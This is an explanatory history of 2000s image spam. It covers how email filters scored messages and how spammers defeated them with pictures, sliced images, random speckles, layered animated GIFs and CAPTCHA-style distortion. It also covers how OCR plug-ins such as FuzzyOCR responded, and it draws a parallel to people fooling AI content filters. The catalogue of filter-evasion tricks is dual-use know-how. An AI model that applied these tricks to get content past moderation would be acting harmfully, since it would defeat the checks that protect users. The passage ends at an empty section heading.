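# Image spam in the 2000s and what it teaches about AI content filters

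## How email filters worked before spam moved into pictures

Image spam is unsolicited bulk email that puts its message in a picture instead of text. The recipient sees an ordinary advertisement for pills or shares, but a program that searches the email for suspicious words finds none, because the words exist only as coloured dots. Virus Bulletin's *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (2006) cites statistics from the mail-security company IronPort that put image spam at 1% of all spam in June 2005 and 16% in June 2006.

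Online services now use large language models to judge whether text and pictures break a written policy. Some people alter content so that these models misread it but a human reader still understands it. Image spam was an earlier contest of the same kind, and it is largely over, so we can check which of its tactics have come back.

Image spam makes sense only as a way to get past email filters. Cormack (2008) notes in *Email Spam Filtering* that spam and filters have opposed purposes, since spam is effective if it evades the filters meant to recognise it. By 2003, filters had become rather good at recognising spam.

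### Four layers of filtering

A sender blocklist is a shared list of IP addresses (the numerical addresses of machines on the internet) that have recently sent spam. The receiving server looks up the address of the machine connecting to it and, if it is on the list, refuses or marks down the mail regardless of what the message contains. New addresses can be added quickly. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) studied the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam on its operators' orders. Of the 40,864 machines that reported deliveries, 81% appeared on one large blocklist. For those listed only after receiving their orders, the median delay was an hour and a half. But blocklists also pushed spammers to keep finding machines with clean addresses, and Kanich and colleagues attribute the growth of large botnets to that pressure.

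Shared signatures work because spam is sent in bulk. Once one recipient has reported a message, a central service such as Razor, Pyzor or DCC can store a fingerprint of it, and other servers can compare their incoming mail with the stored fingerprints. The simplest fingerprint is an exact hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash completely. Only an identical copy will match, so an exact hash almost never flags an innocent message, but a spammer can defeat it by making every copy slightly different. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) predicted that if such checks became a serious obstacle, spammers would switch to "mad-lib techniques", filling the slots of a standard text with varying words. Spammers did make this switch. For example, Storm's operators sent each hijacked machine a template, a list of addresses and word lists,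 and the machine composed a different message for every recipient.

Hand-written rules look for signs of spam in the text or in the headers, the lines that record a message's sender, subject and route. *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf*, the manual of the popular open-source filter Apache SpamAssassin, gives example rules for sender addresses that mix digits with letters and for messages that claim to comply with "senate bill 1618". A few such rules catch a lot of spam at first. Graham found that the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. He then spent about six months adding more features, but the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and each time he tightened the rules, they wrongly flagged more legitimate messages.

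Filters based on word statistics did better. A naive Bayes filter learns from examples which words indicate spam, so nobody has to guess them. Researchers had published the idea in 1998, but Graham's August 2002 essay changed the field, according to MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003). His program starts with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and counts how often each word occurs in each group. From these counts, it computes the probability that a message containing a given word is spam. For a new message, it takes the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines those probabilities into one figure.

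In Graham's mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. For a message that offers no other evidence, the combined probability is:

(0.97 × 0.99) / (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01) = 0.9603 / 0.9606 ≈ 0.9997

The product 0.97 × 0.99 represents the case where the message is spam, and 0.03 × 0.01 the case where it is legitimate. Graham treated anything above 0.9 as spam. The method is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently, which is false of "sex" and "sexy". In practice this did little harm, because few messages scored near the middle of the scale.

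Words typical of legitimate mail count as much as words typical of spam. "Though" and "tonight" make a message more likely to reach the inbox, and for Graham, who received a lot of mail about the programming language Lisp, the word "Lisp" worked as a kind of password. A filter trained on one person's mail therefore differs from everybody else's. In his follow-up talk *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) called this the real advantage of individual filters, because a spammer can tweak a message at home until it passes a public filter, but would have to send out a test mailing to check each tweak against thousands of private ones.

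### How SpamAssassin added up the evidence

SpamAssassin combined these layers by adding up scores. *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2007) describes the program as a set of if-then rules, each with a score. The program sums the scores of all the rules that the message matches and labels the message spam if the total passes a threshold, which is 5 by default. Blocklist hits, signature matches and the output of the naive Bayes module all enter the sum as rules with their own scores. Some scores are negative, so signs that a message is legitimate can offset signs that it is spam.

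The default scores for version 2.63, from O'Reilly's *Sample Rules*, show how this works. On a server that ran both naive Bayes and network lookups, a match in the Pyzor signature service added 3.451 points, a match in Razor 1.511, and a tracking number in the text 0.555. A message that matched in both services and set off no other rule scored 4.962, so it went to the inbox. A tracking number raised the total to 5.517, which counted as spam. On a server with neither naive Bayes nor network lookups, the same tracking number added 1.825 points, because the program had less other evidence to use.

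The threshold was a matter of judgement, and administrators could change it. In the manual, SpamAssassin's developers called the default "quite aggressive". They thought it suitable for a single user but advised internet providers to set it to about 8 or 10. For anyone who insisted on deleting spam automatically, they recommended deleting only messages that scored 15 or above.

### Two kinds of error

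That caution reflects the difference between the two mistakes a filter can make. The detection rate is the share of bad items that the filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it wrongly flags. During one month around the turn of 2003, Graham received about 1,750 spam messages and his filter missed 4, a detection rate of about 99.75%. It wrongly flagged 5 of roughly 7,740 legitimate messages, a false positive rate of 0.06%. He put little trust in the false positive rate because the sample was small and he thought he could fix some of the causes. One of the five was an email from Egypt, written entirely in capitals, that the filter flagged because it resembled a Nigerian scam.

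A spam that gets through wastes a second or two of the recipient's time, while a lost legitimate message may have been a job offer. Graham compared a filter that produces false positives to "an acne cure that carries a risk of death to the patient". The academic paper *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* quantifies the difference by treating one blocked legitimate message as being as harmful as λ missed spam messages. The filter may then block a message only if it is more than λ times as likely to be spam as to be legitimate. Where the sender can repost a blocked message, λ = 9 seems reasonable, so the probability of spam must exceed 0.9. Where a blocked message is lost, the paper uses λ = 999, so the probability must exceed 0.999.

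If a mailbox receives 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, a filter with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate lets 50 spam messages through and loses 10 legitimate ones. Each spam message the owner has to delete by hand counts as 1 point of harm, and each lost legitimate message counts as λ points. Without the filter, the total is 1,000 points. With it, the total is 50 + 90 = 140 points at λ = 9, but 50 + 9,990 = 10,040 points at λ = 999, ten times worse than having no filter. Even if the filter lost only one legitimate message, the total at λ = 999 would be 1,049 points, slightly worse than deleting all the spam by hand.

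*An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* supported this with experiments in which the method was useful at λ = 1 and λ = 9 but not viable at λ = 999, despite its high accuracy. This is a good reason to move suspected spam into a separate folder instead of deleting it. That is an imperfect remedy because, as Graham observed, people stop checking the folder once the filter is good. Spammers benefited from the need to avoid false positives, because it led filters to let doubtful mail through.

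### The spammer's arithmetic

Spam is profitable if the income from the few people who buy exceeds the cost of reaching everyone else. The same is true of paper advertising, but it costs far more to send. Kanich and colleagues cite estimates of $250 to $1,000 to send a thousand pieces of direct mail, with an average response rate of 2.15%. For email they cite a retail price of under $80 per million messages.

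To measure the response to spam, the researchers placed their own machines inside the Storm network and rewrote the links in some of its messages, so that anyone who clicked landed on a harmless copy of the advertised site. One pharmacy campaign went to almost 350 million addresses over 26 days. Receiving mail servers accepted roughly a quarter of the messages. The site received 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, or one purchase attempt for about every 12 million messages sent. Those purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $8 per million messages.

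If delivery had cost $80 per million messages, the campaign would have lost a great deal of money, yet Storm kept sending it. Kanich and colleagues suspect that the botnet's operators sold the pills themselves and so paid almost nothing for delivery. They had intercepted only about 1.5% of the network and estimated that the whole network took in roughly $7,000 a day from this one campaign. They also warned against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns, and the figures date from 2008, after the peak of image spam. The business model is less specific to Storm. When each extra message costs almost nothing to send, income depends on how many messages people see.

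Filters determine how much spam reaches an inbox. In the researchers' test accounts, 0.00683% of the pharmacy messages reached a Gmail inbox, while a commercial filter at their university department, on a slightly permissive setting, let 0.131% through. If readers respond at the same rate, a trick that raises delivery from the lower figure to the higher one multiplies sales by about nineteen without any extra messages, so it can be worthwhile even if it works for only a few weeks.

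### From disguised words to pictures

Early spam tricks targeted keyword rules. MCPmag lists "V1agra", "FREEE Offer" and "un$ubscribe" as typical spellings from the period, which people could read easily but which didn't match the words on a filter's list. Sharma and Lewis, in *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering*, add `m_o_r_t_g-a-g-e` and note that any word can be disguised in endless ways. Someone has to keep updating the filter's list, and it always lags behind the new spellings.

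Disguising a word helped spammers evade a statistical filter only while the disguise was new. Graham's program gave an unfamiliar word a spam probability of 0.4, so a new misspelling added almost no evidence that a message was spam. Once the misspelling had appeared in a handful of spam messages, it became stronger evidence than the correct spelling, because hardly anyone writes "V1agra" in legitimate mail. In early 2003 Graham reported that spammers were aggressively breaking up and misspelling words, and that he still had no trouble catching their messages.

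Adding innocent words is the cleverer attack, because the filter counts them as evidence that the message is legitimate. In the example above, two guilty words gave the message a 0.9997 probability of being spam. "Perl" and "python", the names of two programming languages, each had a probability of 0.01 in Graham's mail. Adding "perl" lowers the message's probability to 0.97, and adding "python" as well lowers it to about 0.25, well below the level at which the filter would block it. But the spammer has to know which words to add, and "perl" wouldn't help against the filter of someone who isn't a programmer. In 2004 another programmer, John Graham-Cumming, added random words to test messages and got 0.04% of them through a Bayesian filter. He found a small set of words that worked on one user, but only after sending that user 10,000 messages and tracking which ones arrived.

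Text filters could not easily stop a message with almost no text. Graham expected spam to shrink to a neutral sentence and a link, and one of the four spams his filter missed was of this type, a note saying that somebody had finished a homepage and asking him to take a look. He was not much worried, because a message that cannot make a sales pitch will not sell much.

A picture removes that handicap. It can show the full pitch, with prices and a brand name in large letters, while the text filter receives only a few harmless words or nothing at all. The security company Sophos, in slides published by Virus Bulletin (2006), said that the best way to defeat text filtering is not to use text. It attributed the timing to bandwidth, which no longer stopped spammers from sending much larger messages by the million. Blocklists and header rules worked as before, but keyword rules and word statistics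 no longer had the text of the pitch to check, and changing a few pixels gave each copy a new exact hash. SpamAssassin's developers added rules for pictures, but by August 2006 spammers were already getting round them. Jake Edge (2006), writing for the news site LWN, took this as a sign that spammers were testing their messages on SpamAssassin before sending them.

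## How spammers hid text in pictures, 2003 to 2006

The programmer John Graham-Cumming started *The Spammers' Compendium*, a catalogue of spammers' tricks, in January 2003, and it moved to Virus Bulletin's website in 2008. In *SPUTR*, Graham-Cumming (2006) wrote that he had collected 55 tricks in three years. He had given each one a joke name, such as "Honey, I shrunk the font", and proposed adding a code for its purpose. Virus Bulletin's list of codes includes "hash busting", or adding randomness so that fingerprints no longer match, and "tokenization avoidance", or preventing a filter from splitting the message into words. The catalogue's dates show when Graham-Cumming recorded each trick, so some tricks are probably older than their entries.

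### From remote pictures to attachments

The first entry, Virus Bulletin's *The Big Picture* (2003), describes an email with no words in it. The filter received a few lines of HTML, the markup language of web pages and formatted email, with a link and the web addresses of two picture files. When the recipient opened the message, the mail program fetched the pictures from a website and displayed an advertisement that the recipient could click to reach the seller's site. By April 2003, some copies also carried ordinary, unrelated text before and after the picture, which gave a statistical filter innocent words to count.

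Filters could use the web addresses to catch spam. In *The Spammer's Compendium*, the talk that launched the catalogue, Graham-Cumming (2003) advised filter writers to treat domain names as words, as his own filter, POPFile, did. Other filters checked the addresses against shared lists of sites that spammers advertised.

Spam that loaded its picture from the web goes back to 1997, according to Carsten Dietrich of IBM in SC Magazine's *The future of image spam*. Spammers liked it because the messages were small, generally under 10 kilobytes, and because they could put the recipient's email address into the picture's web address. When the mail program requested the picture, the spammer learned that somebody was reading mail at that address. Partly for this reason, the makers of mail programs stopped loading remote pictures automatically. In Virus Bulletin, Graham-Cumming names Mozilla Thunderbird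 and the version of Outlook Express in Windows XP Service Pack 2 as programs that blocked them by default.

Spammers then attached the picture to the message as a GIF image. Graham-Cumming's earliest example dates from late 2003. The mail program displayed the attachment without fetching anything, and the recipient saw the same advertisement as before, while the filter received a block of encoded image data. In *Latest weapons in spam battle are images* (2006), Rebecca Herson of the anti-spam company Commtouch said that the picture looked like a screenshot of text, and that people might not realise it was an image until they tried to highlight a word.

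Many of these pictures were still clickable, so filters could check the link. Thomas and Samosseiko (2006), researchers at Sophos, reported in *The Game Goes On* that the company's list of advertised web addresses blocked up to 90% of spam by itself. Some spammers responded by replacing the link with a phone number or a stock symbol. Stock symbols were used for "pump and dump" fraud, in which the spammer buys a cheap stock, promotes it to raise the price and sells to the people who believed the promotion. The victims buy through their own brokers, so the message needs no link, only a picture of a few lines of text.

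The early attachments were identical for every recipient, so filter makers began to block them by their exact hashes. Dietrich writes that by 2005 spammers were varying the border, the background colour or a few random pixels, which made each file unique.

### Single letters and sliced pictures

In January 2006 Graham-Cumming added a trick called "The Small Picture" to the catalogue. The recipient saw an ordinary list of drug names, but some of the letters were tiny GIFs set into the line of text, including, in his example, the "m" in Ambien, the "o" in Propecia and the "e" in Levitra. For Ambien, the filter received an "A", a picture and the fragment "bien". Virus Bulletin (2006) classes this as tokenization avoidance. Like writing "V1agra", it hides the word from the filter, but the reader sees the correct spelling.

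"Chop GUI" followed in the middle of the month. The spammer cut one picture into rectangles and used HTML to put them back together on the recipient's screen, where the joins were invisible. The filter received the rectangles as separate image files, and because the cuts could run through a line of text, any of the files might not contain a readable word. The spammer could also cut each copy differently, which produced new files with new hashes. The catalogue therefore gives this trick both codes, tokenization avoidance and hash busting.

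Spammers had sliced text before they sliced images. Graham-Cumming's 2003 talk describes "Slice and Dice", in which the spammer cut ordinary text into vertical strips and placed them side by side in an HTML table. A person could read across the strips, but a program reading the source code found only fragments of words.

Spammers were still slicing pictures in November 2006, when the security company Marshal reported messages made of several images that fitted together like a puzzle, according to iTnews' *Marshal*. The same article describes spam that the security company Symantec had named "Mr. Ransom". These emails appeared to come from Yahoo groups or other legitimate senders and contained passages from *The Master and Margarita* and other works of Russian literature. Adding innocent text like this was an old trick for misleading statistical filters.

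### Random lines and speckles

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns pictures of text into characters. SpamAssassin's users had discussed it since 2002, and programmers announced OCR plug-ins for the filter within a couple of months of January 2006. Spammers were already preparing for this. Around the time of "Chop GUI", they began drawing random lines across the text or scattering dots over the background.

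Spammers added lines and specks that made an advertisement look scratched or dirty but left it easy for people to read. The lines connected neighbouring letters and the specks resembled small pieces of type, which made the text harder for OCR programs to recognise. The specks also changed the hash of every copy, so they worked against filters that checked for the hashes of known spam images. Some pictures had a block of random pixels in one corner, well away from the text. The block would not interfere with OCR, and its only purpose was to change the hash.

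According to Thomas and Samosseiko, one reason spammers chose pictures was that they could randomise an image without limit and with "little or no impact on legibility". Hardly anyone notices a few changed pixels in a picture of a sentence. Text offers much less room for variation because changing a few characters produces a visible misspelling.

### Animated and damaged files

A GIF file can hold several frames, which the mail program shows one after another. Virus Bulletin's *Animated Noise* (30 August 2006) describes spam that opened with very short frames of random noise and ended with a lasting frame that contained the advertisement. A filter that examined only the first frame found noise, while a person saw at most a flicker before the advertisement appeared. In one example, each noise frame lasted 100 milliseconds, while the advertisement in such files might stay on screen for ten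 minutes.

One variant flashed the word "BUY" in three of the decoy frames, each time in a different place. In Graham-Cumming's example, a "BUY" frame lasted 10 milliseconds and the frame with the advertisement lasted 17 seconds. But the file lists how long each frame is displayed, so a filter could find the advertisement by choosing the frame with the longest time.

Spammers then used a second feature of the GIF format, transparency, to make files in which no single frame contained the whole text. Transparency lets earlier frames show through later ones. Virus Bulletin's *Strip Mining* (16 October 2006) describes a picture cut into 17 horizontal strips, each in its correct position on a transparent frame. The cuts went through the letters, so OCR on any one strip was of little use. The mail program laid the strips over one another until the advertisement was complete. The spammer also added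 decoy frames at the end, after a delay of eight minutes. Few recipients would have waited long enough to see them, but a filter that examined only the last frame would have examined a decoy instead of the advertisement.

Two weeks later spammers were splitting the text pixel by pixel. Virus Bulletin (2006) describes a file that divided the text's black pixels at random between two frames, each transparent where the other's pixels had to show through. Neither a person nor a machine could read either frame alone. The first frame appeared for 10 milliseconds before the second was laid over it, and the merged picture stayed on screen for 100 seconds until a third frame blanked it out. The trick was short-lived because a filter can merge the frames just as a mail program does. By November the developers of SpamAssassin's OCR plug-in said that their latest version did so.

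Other tricks targeted the step before analysis, when the filter opens the file. In November 2006 Graham-Cumming reported that some spammers had switched from the GIF image format to PNG, while others labelled a GIF as a JPEG or deliberately corrupted the file to make it hard to decompress. Corruption helps the spammer only if the recipient's mail program can still display a picture that the filter cannot open.

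### One template, many copies

By the end of 2006, spammers were combining these tricks in a two-step process. *Similarity Search with Multimodal Data* (Wang, 2012) describes it based on image spam that seven email accounts received between December 2006 and February 2007. First the spammer designed a template, a picture with the full sales pitch, and distorted it to defeat OCR. Then a program generated many slightly different copies, so that a fingerprint of one copy would not match the next.

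Wang found four methods of constructing a template:

- **Wave:** the text runs along a wavy line.
- **Animate:** part of the message, such as a web address, is in an animation.
- **Deform:** the letters have irregular, handwritten shapes or mixed colours.
- **Rotate:** the text is at an angle.

The copies differed in 17 ways. The program could move the text slightly on its background, crop the picture differently or resize it. It could add dots, lines, coloured bars, a frame or random polygons. It could also change the font, size or colour of the text, or replace the web address with another that led to the same products. The smallest change altered a few bits of the file and made no visible difference.

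The collection held 1,071 images in 178 batches, each apparently made from one template. Simple changes were the most common. By Wang's counts, 954 images, or 89%, came from batches in which the text moved on its background, and for 276 of these that was the only variation. About a third of all images came from batches with random dots. One of the more elaborate combinations, which varied the text position, line colour, font colour and font type, accounted for 240 images. These proportions are rough because Wang had few accounts and removed some malformed files and all batches with a single image. The collection also contained too few sliced pictures to form a batch.

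A program can make a huge number of different files with a few simple changes. Suppose it can put the text in any of 21 horizontal and 21 vertical positions, choose from ten similar font sizes, and recolour any one pixel of a 400 by 300 pixel image. That allows 21 × 21 × 10 × 120,000, or about 529 million, combinations, and readers would hardly notice the differences. In ClickZ's *New Image-Based Spam*, Craig Sprosts of IronPort compared the copies to snowflakes, because each was unique but they looked identical from a distance.

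Spammers used ready-made software to randomise their images. Dmitri Alperovitch of the security company CipherTrust, quoted in Internet News' *Image-based Spam on the Rise* (2006), said that underground markets had begun to sell fast programs that let spammers send millions of different pictures an hour. Spam had contained pictures before, he said, but changing the picture for every message was new. Botnets supplied the bandwidth and computing power.

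Spammers had to make a template look quite different from clean print to defeat OCR, but changing one bit of a copy was enough to defeat an exact hash. They therefore had little reason to make the copies differ much from one another, and later filters exploited this similarity.

### What spammers took from CAPTCHAs

Wang attributes the distorted templates to CAPTCHAs, tests meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. In the usual kind, the user has to type distorted letters shown on the screen. The first, in 1997, kept programs from submitting web addresses to the search engine AltaVista. Free email services later used CAPTCHAs to stop spammers from opening accounts automatically. In image spam, spammers used the same technique against filters, distorting text so that people could read it but programs could not.

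Researchers at Microsoft had recently worked out what makes such a test hard. *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, by Chellapilla and Simard, showed that machine learning easily broke most of the CAPTCHAs, or "human interaction proofs", then in use. A follow-up by Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2005), divided the task into segmentation, which means finding where each character is, and recognition, which means deciding which character it is. For each of six CAPTCHAs, the researchers wrote a simple program to find the characters and trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to identify them.

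To solve a CAPTCHA with n characters, the attack has to segment it correctly and then recognise all n characters. If s is the segmentation rate and r is the recognition rate for a single character, the overall success rate is:

s × rⁿ

| CAPTCHA | Segmentation | Recognition, per character | Average length | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
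| Yahoo!, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo!, first version | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

Recognition was consistently good, at 82% to 96%, but segmentation ranged from 10% to 95%. Google's CAPTCHA had no background clutter, but its letters were so close together that they often touched. Even a perfect recogniser would have solved only 10.2% of Google's puzzles, because the attack failed to separate the letters in the rest. If the attack had segmented Google's puzzles as well as Register.com's, its actual recogniser would have solved about 46% of them.

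Chellapilla and colleagues give several reasons why segmentation is hard. The program has to try many possible positions, and at each one it may mistake a piece of clutter, or parts of two adjacent letters, for a character. It can learn what letters look like from examples, but there are far too many kinds of non-letter to collect examples of them all. False candidates also increase the number of possible answers. If a program finds 20 candidates and only 8 are real characters, there are 125,970 ways to choose 8 of them.

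Machines were already at least as good as people at recognising single distorted characters. *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) compared a neural network with 44 employees of a large software company at identifying distorted letters and digits, already separated from one another. In all seven experiments, each with a different distortion or type of clutter, the network did as well as the people or better. One distortion made small ripples in the strokes of each letter. At a moderately high setting, people did poorly, but the network still recognised more than 99.5% of the characters. At the highest setting, it recognised over 96%.

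This suggests that drawing lines through the text was a better tactic for spammers than distorting the letters. A line in the colour of the text joins neighbouring letters, which makes them harder for software to separate, but people can still read them well. In the CAPTCHA study, volunteers read strings of eight characters with up to 36 thin lines drawn over them and identified more than 90% of the characters at every level except the highest. Thick lines covered so much of the letters that people struggled too. Spammers could have learned this by trial and error, without reading the research, if they were testing their messages on SpamAssassin, as Edge suspected.

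Spammers also had an easier task than CAPTCHA designers. Chellapilla and colleagues thought a CAPTCHA should let a program through no more than once in 10,000 attempts, since a program can easily try again. A spammer needed far less security, because a filter that could read one picture in three would still miss the other two. And the network in these experiments had trained on 90,000 examples of each distortion, whereas ordinary OCR programs were made for clean scans and failed quickly once the letters were bent or cluttered. The filter's one advantage was that it didn't need to read every character, since a few suspicious words might be enough.

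### Why the text had to stay readable

Distorting the text in an advertisement makes it harder for potential customers to read, as well as for filters. Chellapilla and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" where a puzzle is easy for people and hard for programs. They warned that it might not exist and that it would shrink as programs improved, because people were unlikely to get better at reading distorted text. Spammers can distort text less than CAPTCHA designers can, because someone who wants an email account will make an effort to read a few crooked letters, but the recipient of an advertisement has no reason to.

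In 2006 some spammers tried fonts that people could barely read. By November the tactic seemed to have died out, and Graham-Cumming assumed this was because such spam didn't work. No published sales figures confirm his explanation, but it fits Thomas and Samosseiko's observation that spellings like `\/iagra` had become less common, partly because they were hard to read and made the message look less trustworthy.

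Randomisation could go wrong in the same way. A reader commenting on *Image Spam*, a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2007), described a type of spam in which the layer of speckles covered the text. He wasn't sure whether the spammer had made a mistake or his own mail program had displayed the picture wrongly.

Wang reached a similar conclusion by testing filters. The study's prototype filters often caught copies with kinds of variation they had not been designed for. Wang's explanation is that spammers were "conservative" in randomising pictures because the message had to remain readable, so even a large number of copies stayed close to the original.

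### How much spam was image spam

The best-known figures for the growth of image spam come from IronPort, but they vary by source. Graham-Cumming published figures of 1% of spam in June 2005 and 16% in June 2006, which came from a blog post. Out-Law's *Spam volumes rocket as images bypass filters says security firm* quotes the company's own statement, which gives a rise from "less than 1%" to "more than 12%" over the same period. The statement adds that 78% of image spam passed through older filters, a figure that also served to advertise IronPort's newer ones. In late July 2006 the company reported 21%, according to *Image spam grows to 20 percent of spam* (2006). By December its estimate was between 25% and 45%, according to EDUCAUSE's *Spam Doubles, Finding New Ways to Deliver Itself*.

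Other companies also reported a steep rise in 2006 but disagreed about the level. iTnews' *Image spam triples in three months* gives CipherTrust's figures as 3% in May 2005, 10% in May 2006 and 30% about three months later. eWeek's *IM Attacks and Image Spam Continue to Be Nuisances* reports that Postini, a mail-filtering company, saw image spam fall from about 12% of spam to about 5% during 2005 before it jumped. Dietrich gives IBM's figure for the end of 2006 as more than 40%.

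Each company measured its own sample of mail. IronPort used a monitoring network that covered roughly a quarter of the world's email traffic, according to SC Media's *Use of 'image spam' skyrocketing*. Sophos counted what arrived in its spam traps, addresses that exist only to attract spam. Spammers send in campaigns, so two samples can differ widely if a campaign reaches only one of them.

Image spam's share of all spam also varied by date, so a company could choose a striking number without inventing anything. Symantec measured more than 45% around 16 December 2006 and 35% later that month, according to Computerworld's *Spammers quick to "captcha" through use of images*. At a Virus Bulletin conference session that autumn, a large anti-spam provider said that image spam typically made up 20% to 40% of spam but reached 95% on some days.

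Some figures also give image spam as a share of all email, including legitimate mail, rather than as a share of spam. In May 2007 Schneier quoted Symantec as saying that up to 40 of every 100 emails were image spam, compared with fewer than five a year earlier. If 80% of email was spam, as Symantec estimated for December 2006, then 40% of all email would be half of all spam.

Image spam's share of all spam understates its growth, because the total was rising too. According to IronPort figures in Computerwoche, spam rose from 31 billion messages a day in October 2005 to 61 billion a day in 2006, and the share that was image spam rose from 4.8% to 25%. Image spam therefore grew from about 1.5 billion messages a day to about 15 billion. Another company, Borderware, blamed image spam for the doubling of spam in 2006. That is an exaggeration by IronPort's figures, in which image spam makes up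 about 14 billion of the 30 billion extra daily messages.

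## Filters that tried to read the pictures, 2006 to 2007

The obvious way to filter a picture of text is to convert it to text first, and in 2006 programmers began adding OCR software to SpamAssassin to do this. An early plug-in by Maarten de Boer ran each attached GIF through gocr, a free OCR program, and searched the output for eight words common in the spam he was receiving: "company", "money", "stock", "million", "thousand", "buy", "price" and "don't". Two matches added 3 points to the message's score, and other rules had to add at least 2 more for the message to count as spam.

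### How a program reads a picture

Ostrihon and Rajabiun (2007) wrote in *High Speed Image Part Recognition* that OCR needs a resolution of at least 600 dots per inch, whereas spam pictures had around 75. At 75 dots per inch, a letter has one sixty-fourth as many pixels as at 600.

The program first cleans the picture and reduces it to black and white, treating every pixel darker than a certain level as ink. Random colours spoil this step because no single level can separate the text from the background if some background pixels are darker than some of the letters. Small specks are easier to remove. When spammers put a light "snow" of dots behind the text, the developers of the FuzzyOCR plug-in responded within days by removing small particles before the scan, according to Edge's *Fighting image spam*. But a speck as large as a full stop or the dot on an "i" is hard to remove without damaging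 the text.

Next, the program looks for lines of text and for the blank gaps between letters. If the spammer shifts letters up and down, the lines become harder to find. A coloured shape behind the text can bridge the gap between two letters, and the program then reads the two as one letter.

The program then compares each shape with the letters it can recognise. Thin lines drawn across the text in the background colour cut the letters' strokes. An "m" may fall into three pieces, and the program may treat each piece as a separate character before it tries to recognise any of them. Fumera, Roli and Biggio (2007), in *Image spam filtering using textual and visual information*, list broken characters and noise touching the letters as typical results of the spammers' methods.

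Finally, the filter searches the extracted text for suspicious words. Small errors in recognising letters add up over a whole word. If the program recognises 90% of letters and its errors are independent, it reads all eight letters of "investor" correctly only 43% of the time.

### Four plug-ins for SpamAssassin

By late 2007 SpamAssassin's users could choose from four OCR plug-ins, which Biggio and colleagues describe:

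| Plug-in | How it judges a picture |
|---|---|
| OCR plug-in | Searches the extracted text for listed words, spelled exactly |
| OCRtext | Does the same and also checks properties such as the picture's proportions and file size |
| FuzzyOCR | Works like OCRtext but accepts words that are nearly right |
| BayesOCR | Passes the extracted text to SpamAssassin's statistical text classifier |

Biggio and colleagues write that the first filter, de Boer's, needed only one keyword to add its 3 points, but the code de Boer published required more than one match.

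FuzzyOCR, by Christian Holler, extended de Boer's program. It counts the single characters it would have to add, delete or replace to turn a word in the picture into a listed word, then divides this count, called the edit distance, by the length of the listed word. The plug-in's page on the Apache wiki gives a default tolerance of 0.3, where 0 requires an exact match.

In an example on the same page, a picture contains the words "ATTENTION ALL INVESTORS AND DAY TRADERS", but gocr misreads the "V" as a backslash and a small "l" and returns `IN\lESTORS`. FuzzyOCR ignores capitalization and removes spaces, digits and special characters, which leaves "inlestors". It also looks for listed words inside longer strings, so it can compare "investor" with "inlestor". These differ by one letter out of eight, a relative distance of 0.125, so the word matches. Two wrong letters would give a distance of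 0.25, which still matches, and three would give 0.375, which does not.

If a filter reads 90% of letters correctly and accepts up to two wrong letters, it finds "investor" 96% of the time, compared with 43% for an exact search. If it reads only 70% correctly, it still finds the word 55% of the time, compared with 6%.

Tolerance also produces accidental matches. "Price" has five letters, so one error gives a distance of 0.2, and "pride" and "prince" both match it. The configuration file for a later version in the Linux distribution Debian gives a stricter default of 0.25 and lets administrators set a different tolerance for each word. A seven-letter name such as "Levitra" could contain two errors under the old default but only one under the new. In September 2006, Holler told readers of Edge's article that adjusting the settings for individual words removed almost all the accidental matches.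 A screenshot that really contained spam words would probably still set off the filter.

Holler's plug-in also gave more weight to the text it read. In the Debian version, two matches add 5 points, enough to label a message spam at SpamAssassin's default threshold, and each further match normally adds another point. A damaged GIF adds 2.5 points and a mislabelled file type adds 1.5, so some of the tricks spammers used to stop filters from opening the file now raised the message's spam score.

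### Should a filter correct the errors or learn from them?

One of Edge's readers thought fuzzy matching was a mistake. He wanted to feed gocr's output to a Bayesian filter, errors included, because misreadings such as "Indudry" and "accomplishmems" would quickly become strong signs of spam. Another reader objected that spammers would vary their spelling. The reply was that the errors came from gocr, not the spammer, so they showed that a word had come from an image.

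Holler disagreed, saying that gocr's errors depended on the colours, fonts and sizes in the picture, so they did not repeat reliably, and that its output often contained more junk than useful words. If he was right, new misspellings would keep appearing that a filter had not learned, as had happened with disguised words in ordinary text.

A filter can also use the amount of junk in OCR output as evidence of spam, without learning any particular misspelling. Gargiulo and Sansone (2008), in *Visual and OCR-Based Features for Detecting Image Spam*, took measurements that included the ratio of special characters to ordinary ones in gocr's output and the longest unbroken run of special characters. A classifier using only these measurements correctly labelled 94.8% of 3,395 emails with pictures. Adding measurements of the picture's texture and complexity raised this to 97.0%.

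Those figures are less impressive given that 3,244 of the 3,395 emails were spam, so a filter that called everything spam would have been right 95.6% of the time. The classifier outperformed SpamAssassin with either BayesOCR or FuzzyOCR, but it had been trained on mail from the same collection, while SpamAssassin ran with its standard settings. Gargiulo and Sansone recognised that a poor scan of a legitimate document might produce similar junk, and left that problem for later work.

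### Reading animated pictures

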